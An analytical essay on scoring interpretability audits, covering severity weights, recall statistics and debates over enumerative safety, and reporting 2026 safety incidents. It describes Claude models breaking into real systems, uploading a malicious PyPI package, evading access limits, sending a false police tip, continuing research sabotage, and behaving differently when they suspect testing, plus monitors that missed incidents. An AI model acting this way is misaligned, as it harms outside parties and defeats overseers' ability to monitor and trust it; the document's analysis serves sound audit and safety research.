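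Model judges can look more reliable than they are. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 mental health conversations with the verdicts of two experts, counting any score of 2 or more out of 5 as harmful. The model agreed with one expert 86.8% of the time. But one can work out that this expert called about 82 of 91 conversations harmful, so a judge that called every conversation harmful would have agreed 90% of the time. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. The comparison also can't show whether the model distinguishes a 2 from a 5, because both count as harmful.

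Several models may also share the same errors. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models rated comments on nine scales, such as insult and violence. The models agreed with one another more than human raters did on every scale except genocide, arguably the gravest. Across 34 models, the more capable ones tended to be stricter (a correlation of 0.52). Severity grades could therefore rise when an auditor replaces the judge with a newer model, even if the graded behaviour hasn't changed.

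### The statistical price of a large weight

Even perfect severity weights make a score noisier. In a weighted average, a behaviour with weight 20 has its random error multiplied by 20 and its variance by 400. The usual way to express the loss is

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number of behaviours is the number of equally weighted behaviours that would give an equally precise average, if the results for different behaviours are independent and equally variable. With 13 of AuditBench's behaviours at weight 1 and one at weight 20, the effective number is 33² / (13 + 400), or about 2.6.

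| Weight on one behaviour, with 13 others at 1 | Its share of the total weight | Effective number of behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14 |
| 3 | 19% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 61% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 88% | 1.3 |

Suppose a tool's success rate varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the 14 behaviours are treated as a sample of those the tool might meet, the standard error of the plain average is 6.7 points. If one behaviour has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the standard error rises to 15.4 points. Reducing it to 6.7 points with the same mix of weights would take about 74 planted behaviours, each of which needs its own models.

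Auditors can avoid part of the loss of precision by borrowing from monetary-unit sampling and dividing the runs in proportion to the weights. If the success rates are near 50% and AuditBench's 64 runs per behaviour are independent, chance variation between runs alone gives the plain average a standard error of about 1.7 points and the weighted average one of about 3.8 points. Dividing the same 896 runs by weight would give the heavy behaviour about 543 runs and each of the others about 27, and would lower the weighted average's standard error to about 1.7 points. But the extra runs would only make the estimate for that one severe behaviour more precise. Researchers have to plant more severe behaviours to learn how the tool does on them in general.

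### Scores that need less than exact weights

Consider two invented tools tested on 14 behaviours, of which two are severe, four moderate and eight mild.

| | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on severe behaviours | 40% | 60% |
| Recall on moderate behaviours | 50% | 50% |
| Recall on mild behaviours | 80% | 50% |
| Plain recall | 66% | 51% |
| Weighted recall, severe at 20 and others at 1 | 47% | 58% |

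The simplest remedy is to report the top three rows separately. Judges have to put each behaviour in the right tier, but they seem better at that than at assigning numbers. Separate rows also prevent good results on mild behaviours from hiding bad ones on severe behaviours, and let readers see that the severe row is based on only two behaviours. They don't rank the tools, so anyone who has to choose one still needs a rule.

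Researchers could set a minimum recall for each tier. If the minimum for severe behaviours is 50%, tool P fails however well it does on the other tiers. ISO's defect classes work in a similar way and have the same drawback, because each extra tier is another chance for a good tool to fail. High minimums also require many examples to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool finds at least 90% of severe behaviours, researchers would need to see it find 29 out of 29 independent examples, because a tool with a recall of 90% would do that only about 5% of the time. That is twice as many behaviours as AuditBench has. More runs on the same two severe behaviours wouldn't count as independent examples.

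Scoring each tool by its success rate on the behaviour it finds least often needs no weights, but a mild quirk that no tool can find would give every tool a score of zero. Counting only behaviours in the severe tier fixes this, but the lowest of several noisy success rates tends to be too low, especially with few runs per behaviour.

The last option is to try a range of weights, much as a cost curve does for a classifier. Tool P finds 2.4 more mild behaviours on average, and tool Q finds 0.4 more severe ones. If a severe behaviour counts w times as much as a mild one, Q scores higher when 0.4w is greater than 2.4, which means w is above 6. The weight on moderate behaviours doesn't matter because the tools are equally good at finding them. Judges who put w between 10 and 100 would all choose Q. If their estimates ran from 2 to 20, the choice would depend on whose estimate is right.

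Judges agree much more about the order of severity than about the numbers, but the order alone can confirm the winner under equal weights and can't overturn it. To test whether the order is enough to pick a winner, we can list the behaviours from most to least severe and keep a running total of how many each tool has found. If one tool is never behind, it scores at least as well under every set of weights that respects the order. But the last running total is the plain count, so a tool that is behind on the plain count can never pass. Anyone who prefers Q to P therefore has to commit to a ratio between the weights, even if only to "more than six".

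## What is the case for counting every mechanism equally?

Plain recall counts a mechanism that places commas the same as one that leaks passwords, so it doesn't require choosing a ratio between their weights. There are serious reasons for counting them equally, even though it sounds hard to defend, and most come from a wider dispute about what interpretability is for.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

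Nobody can give a severity weight to a behaviour they haven't thought of, and the worst mechanism in a model may be one nobody has imagined. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic suggested that if they could list every feature in a model, they could check them all for dangerous ones, including kinds nobody had thought to look for.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why such a list would be valuable. Machine learning usually focuses on average performance, but a safety claim such as "this model will never lie" concerns the worst case. A complete set of features might let researchers make claims about everything the model could do. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. It is now called enumerative safety, a phrase that *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* credits to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

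Anyone trying to list all of a model's features has a reason to count each one equally. Any missing feature leaves the list incomplete, and nobody can tell how dangerous it is until someone finds it.

Olah also gave a reason to be wary of searching for particular dangers. People who start with a plausible idea about a network easily find evidence for it, even when it's wrong. Suppose a researcher is looking for the dog-head detector in an image model. The layer before it already detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these to predict dog heads accurately, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the detector is in that earlier layer. An auditor who looks for deception because it tops a list of severe harms could make the same kind of mistake.

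However, equal counting doesn't help with an unlisted mechanism, which is missing from the recall fraction whatever its weight would have been. An auditor might find it by examining more of the model, which is possible under any scoring rule.

The more known suspects an auditor checks first, the less time remains to search the rest of the model. Suppose an auditor has time to examine 100 of a model's 1,000 mechanisms, and one dangerous mechanism is not on the list of suspects. Choosing all 100 at random gives a 10% chance of examining it. If the auditor starts with 20 suspects and picks the other 80 at random, the chance falls only to 8.2%, and the auditor examines all 20 suspects instead of about two. With 100 suspects, no time remains for random picks and the chance falls to zero.

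Equal counting is easier to defend as a forecast of how well a tool would find an unknown behaviour. The only evidence for such a forecast is how well the tool finds known behaviours. If the unknown behaviour is equally likely to resemble any of those in the benchmark, plain recall is the natural estimate. Tool P from the earlier example, which found 66% of all the behaviours but only 40% of the severe ones, would then be a better choice than tool Q, which found 51% of all the behaviours and 60% of the severe ones.

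But an unknown danger may be hard to find for the same reasons as the known severe ones, perhaps because it is rare or because the model conceals it. Let r be the probability that it resembles the severe behaviours, and assume that it otherwise resembles the benchmark as a whole. The chances of finding it are

tool P: 0.400r + 0.657(1 − r)

tool Q: 0.600r + 0.514(1 − r)

Q is better if r is above about 42%. A benchmark can't measure r because it doesn't include the unknown behaviour, so anyone who uses plain recall as a forecast is also making a judgement about danger.

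Barez and colleagues recommend that every analysis state how much of the model it covered. For example, a team should report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. Equal counting suits this purpose well because nobody knows how dangerous the unexamined parts are. The figure still needs careful interpretation, since the unexamined 90% could contain nearly all of the danger or none of it.

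The list that enumerative safety relies on may also be incomplete, because researchers often study a model through a more interpretable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same output by different internal methods, so the model could contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks. Even a complete list of an autoencoder's features might therefore omit some of the model's features.

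### Harm that depends on context

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raises a more basic objection to enumerative safety by arguing that no feature is good or bad in itself. If part of a model responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise a dangerous object. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could draw on features for the date, the location and what users need. None of these is alarming alone, and removing them would make the model less useful.

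The Anthropic researchers had foreseen part of this. They expected a model to need features for deception just to represent the world, so they hoped to show which circuits don't use those features.

If harm comes from combinations of mechanisms, severity weights belong on the combinations rather than on each mechanism. But a thousand mechanisms form 499,500 pairs, and nobody could rate them all. The harm also depends on how the model is used. A mechanism that produces wrong drug doses hardly matters in a model that helps children with spelling, but it could kill someone if the model is used in a hospital.

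A dangerous plan may not exist yet when researchers look for it. The essay quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not have any plans for seizing power, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for finding itself in a jungle. The model could work them out when the opportunity arose.

These are good objections to rating components, but they don't support equal weights. If two mechanisms out of 1,000 are dangerous only in combination, plain recall gives a method that finds one of them half the credit for finding both, even if the danger can't be seen from that one alone. Rating whole behaviours works better, because a rating for "gives patients the wrong dose" covers all the parts that combine to produce the error, however harmless each one looks.

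Auditors would still have to set new weights whenever the use changed, and for that they need the result for each behaviour. A hospital can't tell from a recall of 90%, or from a weighted total, whether the missed behaviours include wrong doses. This dependence on context is a stronger argument for publishing separate results than for any particular way of adding them up.

### Tuning a method to the score

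Researchers change their methods to suit the score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of Google DeepMind's approach to interpretability, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy measure, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal (Goodhart's law).

Severity weights concentrate that pressure on the heaviest behaviours. If one of 14 behaviours has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, a developer who improves recall on the heavy behaviour by 10 points gains 6.1 points on the total score. The same improvement on any other behaviour adds 0.3. The weight is meant to create this incentive, which is useful if the method gets better at finding that kind of danger in general. But the developer might instead learn to spot something peculiar to the test models, such as traces of narrow fine-tuning.

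A published list of priorities also helps people trying to avoid detection. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a company monitors could construct inputs that don't activate them. They add that capable models might learn to hide information from known methods, for example by spreading a computation across many components.

Equal counting also invites tuning. A developer who wants a high plain recall has an incentive to work on whichever behaviours are easiest to find, and those could all be mild. Neither score in the 2025 circuit-discovery competition involved severity, yet Nikankin and colleagues submitted a different combination of techniques for each.

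Severity weights make a score depend more on a few behaviours, so overfitting to one of them does more damage. Organisers could publish the severity tiers but keep the planted behaviours secret and replace them regularly, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check the results. AuditBench and MIB don't use severity weights, so they provide no evidence about how much the weights would worsen overfitting.

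### A measure that stays the same for every reader

Two laboratories that disagree about which harms are worst can still agree on how many edges a method found, which helps when comparing results across papers and years. Barez and colleagues say such comparison is already difficult because researchers test methods against different objectives, choose favourable examples and often leave out simple baselines. It could become harder still if everyone also used their own severity weights.

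As a remedy, they propose an evaluation framework with five dimensions. "Attribution faithfulness" in the table refers to the accuracy of importance scores, not the faithfulness of a circuit.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of ablation? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which ablating them has at least a minimum effect |
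| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

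Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five dimensions, along with failures and unexplained behaviours. None of the dimensions measures harm, so a circuit for commas is tested the same way as a circuit for leaking passwords.

Counting every mechanism equally also has a practical benefit, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several that improved AI systems. One is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Induction heads would probably have counted for very little in a score that weighted mechanisms by expected harm.

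Still, counting mechanisms requires a judgment about where one ends and the next begins. Suppose a method finds nine harmless mechanisms and misses the one that leaks passwords, for a recall of 90%. If the researchers had described the same leak as five separate mechanisms and the method missed them all, its recall would be 9/14, or 64%, even though neither the model nor the method had changed. In a real example, the InterpBench circuit had either 30 edges or 587, depending on the listing rule.

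Researchers may not be able to look up the right division. Barez and colleagues note that several descriptions can fit the same behaviour and that choosing how much detail to use is partly subjective. Even careful answers go out of date. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, an abstract kind of arithmetic. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team then found that both were incomplete.

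The choice of comparisons can also act as a hidden weight. One of the framework's measures of causal validity is

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

with all effects taken as positive numbers. If ablating a component has an effect of 6 on password leaks and 1 on each of two control behaviours, its specificity is 6/8, or 75%. With four more controls on which it also has an effect of 1, its specificity is 6/12, or 50%. Barez and colleagues don't present their measures as the only correct ones, and they acknowledge that some thresholds may be arbitrary and that results depend on the task.

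Unequal weights also don't have to vary from reader to reader, since anyone who applies published weights of 20 and 1 to the same results will get the same score. Equal weights are a sensible shared default, and researchers could report the equally weighted score alongside the score under their own weights, as Hand recommends for the H measure.

Barez and colleagues do weigh errors differently by job when they recommend methods. They prioritize recall for auditing a model, where they treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, and precision for correcting a model's knowledge or steering its answers, where they treat a false alarm as worse. But they don't distinguish between one miss and another.

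### What interpretability is for

How much a stable count matters depends on what people want from the research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned to a "pragmatic" approach. The team judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal, and believes it can have a significant impact without a near-complete understanding of models.

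Barez and colleagues give an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Researchers found a pattern in its activity that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, and then tested the model again. They hadn't fully explained the mechanism, but they could see more of how the model behaved when it didn't suspect a test.

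Under this approach, a team does much of the weighting when it chooses which proxy tasks to build, before it computes any scores. If it builds a task around hidden goals and none around commas, it has in effect given commas a weight of zero.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older aim of understanding networks completely. He compares it to debugging software, where a programmer can insert print statements and learn a little from each, or use a debugger and suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A ranking of today's harms might not apply to those later systems.

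Equal counting fits this position better, since any unexplained part of the model could undermine the explanation of the rest. But Gao's own tests weight parts by their effect on the model's performance. In one, researchers replace the model's activity with what their explanations of its features predict. In another, they check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In both, they measure how much performance drops, which may not reveal that an explanation has missed a rare mechanism.

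Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He proposes to make progress on looser tests and tighten them over time. A commenter on Gao's post argues that the goal is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of complications such as components that compensate for one another.

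One critic of the pragmatic approach calls it a trap, because researchers take on the extra work of looking inside the model and then have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside it. The surviving projects are those that improve the metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic would rather researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

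Others doubt that mechanistic explanation will make AI safe at all. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where many of the risks are.

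The essay also points to disappointing results. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in the Chinchilla model, and the components they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay recommends working instead with broad patterns of activity across many neurons and testing directly whether a model meets a safety objective.

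The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh, given the work on Sonnet 4.5. But that work succeeded by steering a broad pattern of activity, much as the essay recommends, rather than by tracing a circuit. Barez and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the field, also say that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. If the sceptics are right, recall of mechanisms is the wrong thing to measure, whether or not the mechanisms are weighted.

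The camps are closer on scoring than their arguments suggest. Google DeepMind and Gao both insist on regular tests against evidence, and AI Frontiers wants the field's track record to determine how much attention it gets. There is also wide agreement that a search which finds nothing doesn't prove a model safe. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that the errors in current tools rule out very confident conclusions, but also argues for keeping interpretability as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the field's most insidious risk.

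Both sides also worry about rare cases. Olah wants guarantees about the worst case and AI Frontiers argues that explanations will miss it, so a good average would satisfy neither. Plain recall and weighted recall are both averages, and neither shows how much of the model the auditors examined or which behaviours they missed.

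## What would change in a safety audit?

After a safety audit, developers must decide whether to release the model, restrict it or keep testing. In late 2026, the main public accounts of how they decide are system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) and Anthropic's risk reports, which appear every three to six months. These documents contain rates, mostly for single tests, and judgements of severity, which the company makes when it summarises the results. It can be hard to tell how the rates led to the judgements.

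### Rates in the tests, severity in the verdict

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is less restricted in biology and cybersecurity. The system card covers an automated behavioural audit, tests of honesty, the model's attempts to escape the closed environment it runs in, and its willingness to publish harmful code where other programmers would download it. Another part covers the model's internal activity.

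Outside organisations also test the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, checked whether models would continue research sabotage that was already under way. It found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

How dangerous a model is depends on how much harm its bad actions do as well as how often they occur. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its bad actions were rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage with each one. If a new model misbehaves a fifth as often as the old one and does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles.

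Anthropic's overall verdicts do take severity into account. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. It is based on the argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, and reversible from irreversible threats. The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, which is the combination that plain recall handles worst.

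Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". In a test of biological risk, for example, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepts that 15 days falls short of the next danger threshold but asks what number would have crossed it.

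Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the three companies' documents for transparency and verifiability. Comparing the models' safety would be harder, since a "low" rating may not mean the same thing at each company.

### Many small incidents and a few large ones

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

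- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

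Grading an incident by its outcome is hard, as one case shows. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 this led it to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The harm was slight only because of a filter that Anthropic didn't control. A severity weight should reflect what could have happened without the filter, such as detectives following a false lead.

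The September incidents were far more serious. In its assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

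Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about one run in 69 million, but 98% of the transcripts had shown no sign of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's own cyber tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Because the rate depends so heavily on which runs are counted, readers need to know which runs it covers.

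Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did so reliably. Another set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the PyPI upload because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If the three incidents count equally, the recall of this second set is 67%. But the upload worried Anthropic most, and if it counts ten times as much as each of the others, weighted recall is 2/12, or about 17%.

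Anthropic had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested a cyber exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Severity weights can't make up for a missing test, but they might have helped if the people setting them had first asked which events would be worst.

### What interpretability contributes

In that investigation, Anthropic relied mainly on the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The researchers also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability played a smaller part, providing weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with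 its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had internally.

Anthropic's earlier system card for Mythos 5 was more definite. It reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such a finding may change how serious the incidents are, as evidence of fraud does in a financial audit, even though it doesn't change their number.

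A finding like this should meet some standard before it affects a release. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. The claim must be falsifiable, meaning a specific test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning repeated runs identify the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It must also be predictive, meaning people can use it to forecast what the model will do in new conditions.

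Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to the person's sex or to the profession, and only responding to the profession would be a bias. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so researchers need inputs that distinguish between them, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

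Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these requirements. The table includes concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to reach an answer through concepts that experts have labelled.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
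| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are broad judgements in a position paper, and a particular finding could do better or worse than its row suggests. An auditor can also accept weaker evidence for raising an alarm than for dismissing one. A weak sign that a model knows it is attacking a real company justifies more tests. A claim that a suspicious feature is harmless should meet all three requirements before it is used to close an investigation into a severe behaviour.

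### A weighted audit, step by step

An audit that took severity into account from the start could go as follows.

1. List the harms that would change the decision. If finding a behaviour would make no difference to the release, it can go on a list of things to fix later.
2. Assign each harm to a tier, and write down what a discovery in that tier would lead to. Do this before testing starts, so that nobody can move a behaviour after seeing the results.
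3. Plant test behaviours from every tier in copies of the model, using several training methods, because the method affects how easy a behaviour is to find. Include some copies with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.
4. Divide the search effort by tier, and keep some of it for searches with no particular target. Otherwise the known suspects could use up all the time.
5. Set a separate alarm threshold for each tier.
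6. Report the results for each tier, including the false alarms, how much of the model the auditors examined and what they could still have missed.

The following plan uses invented numbers and measures the harm from a miss in checks, where one check is the staff time needed to investigate one lead. If every check takes the same amount of time and reliably settles the matter, the threshold is 1 divided by the harm from a miss, as in the earlier card fraud example.

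| Tier | Example | If found | Planted behaviours | Share of search | Cost of a miss | Check a lead if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Attacks outside systems | Stop the release | 30 | 50% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Moderate | Gets around access restrictions | Add a safeguard first | 20 | 20% | 20 | 5% |
| Mild | Flatters the user | Fix it later | 10 | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| No target | Unknown | Assign a tier, then decide | None | 20% | Unknown | Judge each case |

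A lead with a 1% chance of being real is worth checking if it points to an attack on outside systems, but not if it points to flattery. Checking 100 such leads in the severe tier uses 100 units and finds one real behaviour on average, which avoids a loss of 500 units.

Real incidents are a good source of test behaviours. Anthropic has added a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. In a version built to replicate the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes other behaviours that could be tested, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. But a test set built entirely from past incidents would measure only how well the audit finds the kinds of failure that have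 already happened.

The plan takes a lot of work, since its 30 severe behaviours alone are more than twice as many as AuditBench has in total. Auditors can follow the same steps in a smaller audit, but they will have to report more uncertainty in the last step.

### What a clean result leaves

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a severe hidden behaviour. A company audits the model with a method advertised as having 90% recall and finds nothing.

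Of 10,000 such models, 200 would have the behaviour. If the audit really detects 90% of severe cases, it catches 180 of them and clears the other 20, along with the 9,800 safe models. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is then 20/9,820, or 0.20%.

But the advertised detection rate may come mostly from mild behaviours. An audit tested on 90 mild behaviours and 10 severe ones could find 87 of the mild and 3 of the severe, or 90% overall. Because it would detect only 30% of severe cases, it would clear 140 of the 200 dangerous models. The risk that a cleared model is dangerous would then be 140/9,940, or 1.4%, about seven times as high as the 90% rate implies.

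If p is the chance before the audit, s is the sensitivity to severe cases and f is the share of safe models that the audit wrongly flags, the general formula is

remaining chance = p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

The example assumes f is zero. The weakest input is p, because nobody knows how common severe hidden behaviours are. But whatever p is, a clean result from the 90% audit cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of what they were, while one from the 30% audit cuts them only to seven tenths. Someone who thinks 2% is far too high or too low can still conclude that the 30% audit provides little reassurance.

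A company can also use the formula to work out how sensitive an audit must be. If it will release a model only when the remaining chance of a severe case is below 0.5%, and that chance was 2% before the audit, the audit must detect at least 75% of severe cases.

That sensitivity is itself an estimate, and a perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n independent test cases without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives roughly

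highest plausible miss rate = 3/n

This is the rule of three, which holds with 95% confidence. The next table shows what it implies for an audit that finds every severe behaviour in its test set, again assuming a 2% starting chance of danger.

| Severe test cases, all found | Miss rate could still be | Remaining chance after a clean audit could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.61% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.20% |
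| 100 | 3% | 0.06% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.02% |

An audit needs about 30 severe test cases with no misses before the 0.20% in the example is safe to claim. One miss in 30 raises the highest plausible miss rate to about 15%. The approximation is too pessimistic for very small tests. With five cases and no misses, it gives a limit of 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

The test cases also have to be independent and resemble the real danger. If narrow training has left obvious traces in all of them, for instance, the audit may look much better than it is.

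The rule of three also applies to tests of the model itself. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in the UK institute's test. If the test had used a hypothetical 100 independent inputs, its true rate could still plausibly have been 3%, the rate Opus 4.6 scored. That uncertainty would hardly matter for mild behaviour, but it makes the number of inputs as important as the zero result when the behaviour is sabotage.

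### The price of false alarms

A low threshold for severe behaviours produces more false alarms. Suppose the 90% audit also flags 5% of safe models. Of the 10,000 models, it would flag 180 dangerous ones and 490 safe ones, so only about 27% of its alarms would be real. With 30% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, 11% would be real. An alarm in the severe tier is therefore a reason to hold the release and investigate, but weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

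Developers already accept more false alarms where they fear the consequences of a miss. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, knowing that they would also block some harmless uses. It made a similar choice for Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), and described the wider margin as temporary. The company also grades jailbreaks (ways of getting around the safeguards) by severity, and found no critical ones for either model.

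UK AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, estimated how much cheating the monitor missed using examples that people had already identified, and presented the results as lower bounds. This is a sensible way to measure how common cheating is, but a monitor meant to stop a severe act would need to prioritize reducing misses over reducing false positives.

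The institute also described one case separately, which a table of rates would have counted as one more instance of cheating. During a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### When the model suspects a test

Sensitivity measured on planted behaviours may not hold if the real model can tell it is being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, warns that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than expected.

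Interpretability is useful here because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it made the results look better or worse, or by how much.

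The effect on an audit depends on which scenarios make the model suspect a test. Suppose auditors run ten scenarios aimed at a severe behaviour, and each would reveal it 20% of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once is 89%. If the model recognises a random 43% of scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to 70%. If it recognises every scenario of this kind, the chance is zero. Audits may be especially likely to miss severe behaviours this way, because an invented opportunity to do something catastrophic can look more like a test than an ordinary request for help. A sensitivity figure averaged over all tiers would hide this problem.

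Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world. The results could be false alarms about models that would never harm real people, but the PyPI upload is a good reason not to assume so.

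Researchers can suppress signs of test awareness inside a model and run the tests again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. A weighted audit would do this first for the severe tier and report both sets of results. If the rate of severe behaviour rises under suppression, the original clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

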